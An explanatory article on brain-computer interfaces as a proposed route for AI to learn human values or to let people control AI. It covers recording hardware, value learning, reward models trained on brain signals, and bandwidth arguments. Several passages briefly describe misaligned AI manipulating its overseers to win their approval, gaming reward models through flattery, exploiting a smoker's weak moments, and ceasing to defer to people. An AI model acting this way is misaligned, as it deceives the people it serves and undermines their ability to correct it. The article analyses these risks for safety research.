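# Brain-computer interfaces as a way for AI to learn human values or to control people

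## What brain-computer interfaces do and why they entered the debate about AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer, in one direction or both. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, credits Vidal with coining the term in 1973. By 1977 a person had moved a cursor on a screen using brain activity alone, according to *From vision to reality* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a research paper on the technology's promises and risks. Most work since then has been medical. BCIs let some paralyzed people type, speak through a computer or move a robotic arm, and help some stroke patients regain movement.

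Writers on the risks of AI were discussing brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) by 2014. In 2017 Elon Musk and others promoted them as a way for people to keep up with machines more capable than themselves, and perhaps to keep control of those machines. Whether BCIs could help people do this, or would instead make it harder, depends first on what the hardware can record and change in the brain.

### Reading, writing and the closed loop

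Read access is the ability to record brain activity, and write access is the ability to change it directly, for example by electrical stimulation. A cap of electrodes that lets someone pick letters on a screen has only read access. A deep brain stimulator that sends a constant pulse to calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease has only write access, and surgeons have been implanting such stimulators for at least 30 years. Some researchers, including Jain and colleagues, reserve the name BCI for devices that record. The Council of the European Union paper uses a broader sense that includes devices that only stimulate. Yin and Tu (2026) observe in *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation* that most interfaces that work from outside the skull do little except read.

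A computer can't use recorded brain activity until a decoder, a trained program, turns it into words, movements or estimates of a mental state. Jain and colleagues describe the usual steps: software cleans noise out of the signal, isolates features that the user can reliably change, classifies their pattern and translates the result into a command. The blogger Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, gives the example of a person with paralysis who has about a hundred electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. When researchers ask the person to try to move an arm to the right, perhaps 38 of the electrodes detect neurons firing. When the person tries to move it left, perhaps 41 others do. After many attempts at different directions and speeds, the program has a map from firing patterns to intended movements, and the person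 can steer a cursor by trying to move.

That training works because the researchers know what the person is trying to do at each moment. For example, they can ask the person to try to move left. A decoder for wishes or values is much harder to calibrate because people can't start wanting something when asked.

A decoder can also add material that never came from the brain. Researchers still dispute reports of turning scalp recordings into free text, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces. One reason is that the language model inside such a decoder can produce fluent sentences from general language patterns or memorized data, with little input from the recording.

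In a closed loop, a system records brain activity, acts on the person in response, and records the result. Such a system can change what neurons do even if it only reads from the brain and never stimulates it. In 1969, Eberhard Fetz showed this by wiring one of a monkey's neurons to a dial that the monkey could see. When the neuron fired, the dial moved and the monkey got a banana-flavored pellet, and over time the monkey learned to make the neuron fire. Wait But Why counts this as the first real brain-machine interface.

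Loops that include stimulation act on the brain more directly. An adaptive deep brain stimulator adjusts its pulses to the brain activity it records. Yin and Tu cite a study in which patients did better with adaptive stimulation than with a well-tuned constant pulse.

### What the recording methods pick up

Urban grades recording tools by how many neurons they cover, how finely they resolve activity in space and time, and how much surgery they need. None of them does well on every count. On figures drawn mainly from Jain and colleagues, Yin and Tu, and Wait But Why, the main methods compare as follows:

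| Method | Coverage | Finest detail | Speed | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Broad areas of cortex | A few centimeters | Milliseconds | None |
| fNIRS (near-infrared light through the scalp) | Outer 1.5–2 cm | Centimeters | Blood response peaks at about 6 seconds | None |
| fMRI (magnetic scanner) | Whole brain | About 1 mm | Blood response peaks at 3–6 seconds | None |
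| Functional ultrasound | A field of about 13 × 16 mm | About 0.1 mm | About two images a second, of a slow blood response | An opening in the skull, or an implant that lets sound through |
| Surface electrodes (ECoG) | Cortex under the electrodes | Millimeters to a centimeter | Milliseconds | Electrodes under the skull |
| Electrodes in the cortex | A patch a few millimeters wide | Single neurons | Milliseconds | Electrodes in brain tissue |

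fNIRS, fMRI and ultrasound all track blood, which reaches active neurons with a delay, so they follow thought well behind the pace of speech. fMRI makes up for this with coverage, and researchers have used it to map where the cortex responds to the meaning of words. It also needs a scanner that nobody can wear. Even at a resolution of one cubic millimeter, each point in the image averages the blood supply of some 40,000 neurons.

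EEG is quick, cheap and portable, but each electrode picks up, through the skull, the summed activity of millions of neurons or more. Wait But Why compares it to microphones on the outer wall of a baseball stadium, which pick up the cheering but none of the conversations. The Council of the European Union paper also cites estimates that 15–30% of people may be unable to produce signals robust enough to operate a BCI reliably.

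Electrodes inside the cortex do record single neurons, but very few of them. Urban puts the number of neurons in the cortex at about 20 billion, so a thousand electrodes that each recorded one neuron would sample one in 20 million. That is enough to control a cursor, because neuroscientists have mapped the motor cortex well and a small sample of it shows where a person wants to move their hand. They have no comparably good map of what a person values. Several structures they link to emotion and reward also lie deep in the brain, and fNIRS cannot reliably measure anything below the cortex (*Linguistics and Human Brain*, 2026).

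Ultrasound may ease the trade-off between surgery and detail. So far, researchers have used it to map brain activity during a task only in people with a skull implant that lets sound through, and Yin and Tu report that nobody has yet decoded a task through the intact human skull. In June 2026 the company Aleph published a partial advance in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). It made a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the skull over four minutes with the help of injected microbubbles. The image shows anatomy, but Aleph still has to track the changes in blood flow that go with neural activity, and wants to do so without the bubbles.

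### How devices change brain activity

Stimulation has its own trade-off between depth, precision and surgery. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses from a coil on the head to induce currents in the cortex below. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp and affects broad regions at once. Both leave the skull intact, but neither can single out a small target deep in the brain. Focused ultrasound might be able to do so. Researchers have used it to change activity in the human cortex and have built systems that aim deeper, but the skull weakens, distorts and shifts the beam by amounts that vary from person to person. Yin and Tu therefore treat the dose that reaches the target as one of the main unsolved problems. Surgery avoids this problem because deep brain stimulation puts electrodes directly into the chosen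 structure, and electrodes in the cortex can deliver current as well as record.

Writing precisely to the brain is harder than reading from it, whatever the method. The researcher Flip Sabes explained to Urban that a recorded pattern of neural activity cannot simply be played back. Neurons influence one another, so making one repeat its recorded activity does not make the rest repeat theirs, and a current aimed at one cell also hits its neighbors. Nobody can yet write a particular belief into a brain, but shifting a mood or an urge takes far less precision.

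AI control of brain stimulation is at an early stage. Yin and Tu mention a controller for deep brain stimulation that learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Its developers have tested it only in a computer model of the relevant brain circuits.

### Value learning, human ratings and misaligned AI

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want or care about from data about them. The data can be choices, words, ratings or, as some now propose, brain recordings. This is hard because many different sets of values fit the same behavior. Someone who orders dessert every night may care more about sweetness than about health, or may care more about health but have poor self-control, and even a complete list of their orders would not show which is true. The system needs either an assumption about how well people act on their values or another kind of evidence,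 which brain recordings might provide.

Chatbot developers already do something close to value learning when they train on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and if A leads by two points, people prefer it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information. It also records only what the rater approved of at that moment, so a persuasive wrong answer can score higher than a correct one that is clumsily written. Neural feedback would replace or supplement these ratings with brain signals.

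A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Sometimes the developers score the wrong thing, and the system raises its score without doing what they wanted. In other cases the system learns a goal that earned high scores in training but produces unintended behavior when conditions change. People can tolerate much misalignment in a system they can check, correct and switch off. The control problem is how to keep that ability as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. A misaligned system would benefit from influencing its overseers, because their approval shapes its training and they could stop it if they objected.

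### How the two subjects met

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that people enhanced by BCIs could compete with purely artificial systems. Elon Musk, who founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, was more hopeful. In February 2017 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that a fast interface to the brain could help people and machines achieve symbiosis, and that it "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The usefulness problem is that people may become useless as AI advances. Musk thought symbiosis was mostly a matter of bandwidth, the rate at which information passes through a channel, in bits per second.

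Urban's essay followed in April and gave Musk's reasoning at length. Musk argued that people convey information slowly, by typing with their thumbs or speaking, so an AI that thinks much faster would have little use for them and would act independently. With a fast enough link, the AI would stop being separate and feel like another layer of the person's own mind. When Urban asked whether such an interface would be enough, Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

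Wait But Why also contains an early version of the opposite worry, that an interface able to put information into the brain might let a hacker change a person's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. Urban called this the scariest paragraph in the post, but trusted that a "brain security" industry would develop to deal with it. MIT Technology Review's contemporary reply, *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, questioned feasibility instead, saying that Musk had not explained how to get from crude recordings to the device Urban described.

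Sam Altman, who had founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk and others and now runs it, made a broader case the same year. In *The Merge*, he proposed joining a person and an AI so closely that they act as one agent, and called this "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He did not think merging required electrodes. Close friendship with a chatbot might be enough, and he thought the merge had already begun with phones that "tell us what to do" and feeds that "determine how we feel". He found those feeds hard to resist and did not like what they had done to him. His first examples of merging are thus cases of software steering people without access to their brains.

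By November the two lines of thought had appeared together. Cussins (2017), in *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, quoted Musk's remark and then discussed the Morningside Group, 27 people including neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers. The group had warned in *Nature* of a path toward decoding people's mental processes and directly manipulating the mechanisms behind their intentions, emotions and decisions.

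On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex so that he could move a cursor, according to Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which has the same title as Altman's essay. Musk has not changed his account of what the company is for. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

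OpenAI gave different reasons for investing in a BCI company. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) announced that it was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a research company that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. Merge Labs wants to develop interfaces with much higher bandwidth that combine biology, devices and AI. OpenAI says that people benefit each time they get a more direct way to express intent, and that BCIs will offer a natural way to interact with AI. It does not list alignment or control among its reasons. It does expect AI software to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", which leaves more for the software to interpret when the signals are weaker.

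People discussing BCIs as an answer to AI risk often conflate ideas that need different hardware. The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three. Enhancement would make people more capable, with new senses or better thinking. A merge would join people to an AI. An alignment aid would leave people unchanged and use recordings of their brains as training data, to give AI systems more and better information about how humans think and what they value. The first two need devices that can write to the brain as well as read from it, and probably breakthroughs in implants. An alignment aid only needs to read from the brain, and existing non-invasive devices might be enough to start on it.

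Supporters claim that richer interfaces would let AI systems learn what humans value and would keep humans in charge. Learning values this way would work only if brain recordings contain information about a person's values that words, choices and ratings leave out, and if a decoder can extract it. Critics expect interfaces mainly to give an AI new ways to influence the people who are supposed to direct it. This could happen with less capable technology, because a system that measures approval only roughly and has some way of acting on the person could raise the measurement without learning what the person values.

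## The theoretical case that brain data would help AI learn values

Many sets of values can fit the same choices, as with the person who orders dessert every night. Mathematical work on value learning shows how serious this problem is and helps identify what brain recordings could add.

### Why choices leave values open

Researchers usually study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns behavior that earns a high total. In the inverse version, it starts from someone's behavior and tries to work out the reward function behind it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) found that many reward functions fit the same behavior, even if the person always acts optimally. For example, a reward of zero for everything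 always fits, because no behavior is then better than any other. The paper suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

Real people forget things, plan badly and have biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this makes the problem of inferring what people want from their behavior much worse. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's skill and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits the person whenever p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

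For any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. Collecting more observations doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails too. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd pairs are about as short as possible. In one, the person wants nothing and has a planner that outputs their behavior regardless. In another, the person's only reward is for doing whatever they do. Both take little more than a description of the behavior, which every explanation needs anyway. Armstrong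 and Mindermann argue, though they cannot prove, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to include the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for wine.

Any realistic pair also has a counterpart that replaces R with −R, so that the person hates everything they seemed to like, and has a planner that always pursues the opposite of what they want. The two changes cancel, so the behavior is identical, and the description is barely longer. An AI that settled on this counterpart would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

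Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as rational, and that these cannot come from observation alone. They don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind, and an AI could use them too.

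### Three people who buy cigarettes

Suppose an AI knows only that someone buys a pack of cigarettes every morning. At least three kinds of people would do this. Ann enjoys smoking, has thought about the risks and accepts them. Ben wants to quit, but each morning he gives in to a craving. Cara also wants to quit, but every day she calculates that next month would be a better time.

Cara's error is systematic, and *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) includes a mathematical model of a smoker who makes it. Such errors can come from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1 / (1 + d) of its full value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth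 day, that person switches to preferring the $100.

Now suppose that quitting gets harder the longer Cara smokes. With invented numbers, the difficulty of quitting s months from now is e^(s/2), and she discounts it by multiplying it by 1 / (1 + s). The difficulty then feels like 1 if she quits today, 0.82 if she quits in one month, and 0.91 if she quits in two, so she decides to quit next month. When next month comes, she does the same calculation and decides to wait another month, so she never quits.

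Observing more of their behavior would help to tell these people apart. Ben might take a longer route to work to avoid the shop, while Cara would see no need to. Evans and colleagues built a program that uses clues like this. In one test, a simulated person chose a donut shop in two episodes and a vegetarian café in one. A program that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. It could do this because its developers had specified which biases to consider, and that choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

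The AI could also ask, which is easy and often works. But Ann might claim out of embarrassment that she wants to quit, and Cara would sincerely predict that she will quit next month. In the formal framework, answers are more behavior that the AI has to interpret.

Brain recordings could separate some of the possible explanations but not others:

| Explanations | What could separate them | What would stay open |
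|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben | Signs of conflict or self-control at the moment of purchase | Whether Ben's craving or his wish to quit counts as what he wants |
| Ben or Cara | Signs of what each expects to do next month, recorded while they plan | What Cara would choose if she understood her mistake |
| Ann or someone who wants nothing and buys by rote | Signs that the brain compares options before the purchase | Which features of the options matter to her |
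| Ann or her mirror image, who hates smoking and acts against her own wishes | Nothing, without an assumption about which signals mean "good" | Whether to help her smoke or help her stop |

All of this depends on whether the brain holds a usable signal of value, which is an experimental question. If it does, recordings would show part of the planner at work, not only the behavior it produces. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that adding brain data to inverse reinforcement learning could narrow the range of answers and make the method rely less on assumptions about how rational people are. For example, if recordings showed the brain comparing options before each purchase, a planner that ignores rewards would be an implausible explanation of the person's choices.

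But brain recordings alone don't show whether a signal represents benefit or harm. Suppose researchers find a quantity in the brain that is high for whichever option people go on to choose. They could call it benefit and describe the brain as picking the most beneficial option. They could also flip its sign, call it harm, and describe the brain as picking the least harmful option. Both descriptions fit the brain's wiring equally well. In practice, researchers would test the signal on an easy case, such as giving water to a thirsty person, and assume that the person likes it. This is also a normative assumption, but nobody is likely to dispute it.

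Ben's case needs a more controversial assumption. A perfect recording might show both the craving and the wish to quit, but someone would still have to decide which an AI should serve. "Preference" may just be a useful label that observers give to many brain processes working together, rather than a separate part of the brain.

### What recordings could add to training

Robert Long proposed three ways to use brain recordings as an alignment aid, most of which came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In the first, imitation, a model would learn to predict a person's brain recordings along with what the person writes, or would use the recordings as extra information while predicting the writing. Long worries that a model trained only on text could learn to produce human sentences using inhuman concepts. Training on recordings might push it to think more as people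 do.

Mineault and colleagues call a similar idea brain-informed process supervision. In process supervision, developers train a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to be most useful where people struggle to label examples or explain what they did, as with moral judgments or avoiding a car accident. It might also help where people's thoughts and behavior differ, as when someone flatters a colleague.

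They argue that brain data is worth collecting only if it provides information that behavior cannot, or provides more information per dollar. They cite an estimate that a wide range of human behavior conveys at most 10 bits per second. Decoding speech from electrodes has reached 13 bits per second, but the best rate they found for fNIRS was below 0.1. These rates measure how fast people can transmit words or selections, which is weak evidence of how much a recording reveals about values.

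Long also proposed using brain recordings to get a richer approval signal. When a person compares two answers, the AI learns at most one bit of information. A recording might also show how strongly the person approved and what else they felt. Long left open whether this would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested that recordings could supply many ratings at once. An answer might score 4 out of 10 for approval, 7 for humor, 6 for cringiness and 1 for grossness. He thinks all these reactions are present in the brain, but that nobody can introspect on 15 of them at once.

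Fifteen independent ten-point scales could hold about 50 bits. Real reactions overlap and recordings are noisy, so the true figure would be much lower. Byrnes noted that some of the relevant structures are deep in the brain, and that skin conductance or facial expressions might be easier to measure. He had no opinion on whether 15 scales would help with alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

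Developers would also have to find out which brain activity goes with which reaction. Most obviously, they could record people's brain activity while they report their reactions, and train a decoder to match the two. But this decoder would learn to predict reports. If people tend to report approval of flattering answers, it will learn to predict that approval, and will have little advantage over asking them. Developers could instead calibrate the decoder where reports are reliable, for instance on disgusting smells and simple jokes, and then apply it to harder questions, but this assumes that the same activity means the same thing in both settings. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward, and that brain data is noisy and differs from person to person.

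Long's remaining proposal is to use brain recordings in value learning, where they would narrow the set of values that could explain someone's words and choices. He said this was the most common suggestion he heard, but that it was hard to develop without knowing more about how the brain represents value. Donoso has since made a more specific proposal.

### Reinforcement learning from the human brain

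Donoso, of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, starts from the fact that people's voluntary actions originate in their brains. He writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for the person's observable actions, such as speaking, typing and rating answers. A(t) reflects only part of B(t), and the recordings available to researchers, B*(t), reflect another part. He hypothesizes that B*(t) includes things that A(t) leaves out, such as hesitation and motivation, and that AI systems could learn from them.

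If A(t) depends only on B(t), then B(t) must contain at least as much information about the person's values as A(t) does. But an AI will have access only to B*(t), which could easily contain less information about those values than one honest sentence from the person. The argument therefore doesn't show whether B*(t) adds anything to A(t), which is what matters.

Donoso calls his main proposal for alignment reinforcement learning from human brain. People would rate a chatbot's answers as they do now, but while wearing an EEG cap or lying in an fMRI scanner. Software would turn activity in areas linked to valuation into a number. These areas include the ventral striatum, which responds to expected rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks how much people value very different kinds of goods. The chatbot would then learn to maximize

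J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α·B_val(x, y) − β·log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a request, y is the chatbot's answer and E is an average over many of both. The score r comes from a reward model trained on ordinary ratings. B_val is the number from the brain data, and α sets how much it counts. The last term penalizes the chatbot, π_θ, for drifting from an earlier version of itself, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the B_val term, this is the standard method of training on human ratings.

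The effect of the new term depends on what the brain signal tracks. Suppose a flattering answer has a rating score of 2 and a correct but blunt one has 1.5, the earlier chatbot was equally likely to give either, α is 0.5, and β is 1. Without brain data, a fully trained chatbot would be about 1.6 times as likely to give the flattering answer as the blunt one. If the signal tracks pleasure, and B_val is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the blunt one, the ratio rises to 2.7. If the signal tracks the reader's unease at being flattered, and B_val is −1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the blunt one, the chatbot would be equally likely to give either.

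A chatbot in training also produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so Donoso expects that a second program might have to predict the brain signal for answers nobody has seen. The chatbot could learn to exploit this program's mistakes, as it can with a reward model.

Some of Donoso's other suggestions avoid rewarding brain activity directly. Training could use signals of confidence to give more weight to ratings a person was sure about, and signals of surprise to identify answers to review more closely. These uses seem less risky because the rating still determines what counts as good. Donoso does not test his proposals, but *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) reports some success in using EEG signals of satisfaction to improve a language model's output.

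Donoso considers some valuation signals more objective than ratings because they arise automatically, without intention. But this is also a reason to distrust them, since an automatic response may be closer to a craving than to a considered judgment. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain's rewards depend on the state of the body, so water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but not to someone who has drunk enough. Rewards also change over a lifetime. Ben's brain would probably respond more strongly to a cigarette just before he smokes than just after, though his opinion of smoking is the same at both times.

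Recording people in different moods would average out some of this variation. But Ben craves a cigarette every morning, so the average could still favor smoking. Developers could give more weight to signals of self-control, assuming that restraint reflects what people really value. That works for Ben but works badly for someone who keeps to a harsh diet out of anxiety and would be happier without it.

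Considered judgments usually take time, and people can often put them into words. Brain data is therefore likely to add less to what an AI knows about these judgments than to what it knows about quick reactions, including some that people would reject if they thought about them.

### Emotions shared with other mammals

Neuroscience could also help AI learn values without recording each user's brain. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) restates an idea from an earlier paper by Sarma and Hay that human values come from mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part consists of emotional systems that people share with other mammals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) lists these as play, panic and grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care.

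An AI that started with this knowledge might need fewer examples to learn the rest. This matters if it acts in the world while still learning, because each misunderstanding could do harm. The knowledge would also supply some of the normative assumptions that inverse reinforcement learning needs. An AI that assumed people dislike fear and care about their children would have little reason to take the mirror-image explanation of their behavior seriously.

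The 2017 paper also contains the best objection to relying on this research. Many findings in psychology have failed to replicate, and researchers disagree about what emotions are. Some think emotions are programs that evolution has preserved across species. Others, including psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, argue that people largely construct them through social inference. If Barrett is right, a list of mammalian emotions is a poor starting point. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to replicate the most important findings before anyone designs AI around them.

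Even a correct list would leave many disagreements unresolved. Ann and Ben may both enjoy nicotine and fear lung cancer but still disagree about whether to smoke.

Byrnes has a related but more ambitious plan, which Mineault and colleagues summarize. He estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fairly simple, genetically specified circuits that provide the rewards for this learning. Byrnes thinks an adult's learned brain is too complex to understand directly, so he would study the innate drives behind social and moral feelings and build an edited version of them into AI. This approach needs much less information about what any particular adult wants, but it requires an understanding of social drives that neuroscientists don't yet have.

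### Priorities from the 2023 workshop

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to discuss how neurotechnology could help with alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they sorted their ideas into six clusters. Three concerned human knowledge and values directly: using BCIs to extract human knowledge, studying how people form values, and using BCIs to create a reward signal for AI. The other three were enhancing human abilities, combining human and AI thinking ("cyborgism"), and reproducing a brain's functions in a computer (whole brain emulation).

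In one very ambitious version, the reward signal would measure the well-being of humanity through widely available BCIs. In another, an AI would observe people's reactions to hypothetical actions. This might catch some terrible plans early, but a person's immediate reaction to an unfamiliar proposal can be wrong, especially if the AI chose how to describe it.

Participants split into groups to rank the clusters by development time, feasibility and impact on alignment. They judged that the approaches with the most impact would generally be the slowest to develop and the least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception because they expected it to be difficult but not to have a correspondingly large impact. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organizers quickly did that ranking themselves.

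These rankings are rough impressions from a short meeting. They also leave out much of the difficulty, because feasibility was defined assuming good enough hardware and impact was defined assuming success.

The organizers recommended exploring many approaches before investing heavily in one. They saw promise in methods that measure the whole brain at low resolution, because these can produce useful results while the technology improves. Electrodes inside the brain give more detail but damage tissue. The Utah array, for example, destroys about 200 neurons for every neuron it records.

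They had two larger worries. Brain hardware takes a long time to develop and might arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Brain data could also improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety, in which case they thought it should perhaps not count as an alignment method.

One reader of the workshop report suggested a cheaper way to start. Developers already use AI ratings in place of some human ones, but a rough signal of fear or disgust from several people might be more trustworthy than those AI ratings. Researchers could test this now with EEG or even the skin sensors in a watch.

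### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Even perfect knowledge of people's values would not make an AI act on them. Sarma and colleagues describe Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. A capable AI could learn that a smoker wants to quit, and when his resolve is weakest, and use this either to help him or to sell him more cigarettes.

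Donoso's method is meant to connect knowledge to goals by rewarding the chatbot for answers that people value. But the chatbot could learn to pursue the score itself, even if it can distinguish raising someone's valuation signal from serving their values.

Imitation has a similar gap, because a model that learns to predict a kind person's thoughts might become kind or might only become good at predicting kind people. The choice of person matters too. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans fight wars and favor their own groups, and they recommend copying selected traits instead of whole minds.

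Sarma and colleagues, like Byrnes, would deal with the gap by designing an AI's goals and intelligence together. If this worked, concern for people would be one of the AI's drives. More data about human brains could help specify the right drives, but better data might also make an AI less likely to defer to people if it concluded that it already knew what they wanted. Developers would have to study the AI itself to find out whether it had adopted the intended goals.

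## The theoretical case for and against a faster link

A faster link between brains and computers might help people control AI even if the AI learned nothing new about their values. People could use the link to follow what an AI is doing and to instruct or correct it sooner. How much this would help depends on whether slow communication is the reason people might lose control.

### The argument from slow communication

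In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk estimated that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. He was counting each token as one bit, but a more careful count gives a similar answer. If a five-letter word carries about five bits, a person would have to produce more than 17,000 words a day to average more than one bit per second. Musk said that communicating with people would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI, which he expects to communicate at terabits per second and get bored waiting for them.

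The argument for a faster link holds even if AI doesn't get bored, because a system that can take a thousand steps while its user types one sentence has to either wait or take most of those steps without guidance. Musk suggested that Neuralink users might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. But he conceded that squeezing thoughts into a few words may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters. He expected faster communication to be "far more verbose", much as software became bloated once memory was cheap.

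In an interview with Axios, Elon Musk compared people in a world of smarter machines to gorillas and orangutans, which humans have pushed into small habitats. But gorillas lost their land because humans were more capable and wanted other things, and communicating faster with humans would not have changed either fact.

Saturnin Pugnet (2026) argues more broadly, in the manifesto *Phase Lock*, that AI keeps getting more capable while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it does not improve, partly because they still work through keyboards and screens. He calls this the "bandwidth problem" and describes two responses. Alignment-by-control constrains the machine from outside, while alignment-by-integration couples human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet thinks control can hold for a few years but only integration will last. He says people would have to settle the terms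 during a brief "Phase Lock Window", before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

Pugnet wants BCIs to provide more bandwidth, training data about human values, and a blueprint for aligned AI. A faster channel out of the brain would mainly help people direct an AI. Understanding an AI depends more on how quickly a person can take in information and think about it.

The manifesto takes its title from physics, where phase lock occurs when an oscillator matches its rhythm to an external force. Under that definition, one side follows the other. A close link between a person and a much more capable AI could leave the person following, unless the person kept some way to overrule the AI. Being able to overrule it would be a form of control, so integration may not replace control as fully as Pugnet suggests.

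In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Tom Burns asks the more practical question of whether BCIs could help people oversee advanced AI in real time and intervene faster. He also considers whether this is technically and economically feasible within five years. The institute, which funds research on neurotechnology and AI safety, says it has supported a project with the same aims, meant to produce a review and a research roadmap. It hopes neurotechnology will help people keep "meaningful control" by narrowing the gap between human and machine thinking. An overseer who only needs to interrupt an AI could do it with a single reliable signal, which would not require a merge or even a very high data rate.

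### Where the figure of 10 bits per second comes from

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits per second, measured by how much uncertainty a person's actions resolve each second about the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that this measure leaves out actions that don't change the outcome. When someone types, for example, it counts which key they press, because that changes the text, but not how hard they press it or whether they blink between keystrokes.

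Zheng and Meister's example is a fast typist who produces 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, this is 10 keystrokes per second. If each keystroke were equally likely to be any of the 26 letters, it would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But English is highly predictable, and *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the figure at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. Ten keystrokes at about one bit each make 10 bits per second. Meister also told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which gives the same rate because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

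The same method gives broadly similar rates for activities as different as memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in far more information. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that Zheng and Meister started from the 6 million cones in one eye, each of which can transmit about 270 bits per second. Together the cones can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the typist's output.

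Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that people can select and prioritize information at 3 to 4 bits per second. They based this on people's accuracy at a task as they varied its uncertainty and how long people saw it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite higher estimates of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech estimate must be based on a different way of counting information from the typing estimate, because at one bit per character, 39 bits per second would be about 470 words a minute, which is faster than anyone talks. All these rates are within about a factor of ten of one another and are tiny compared with a terabit per second.

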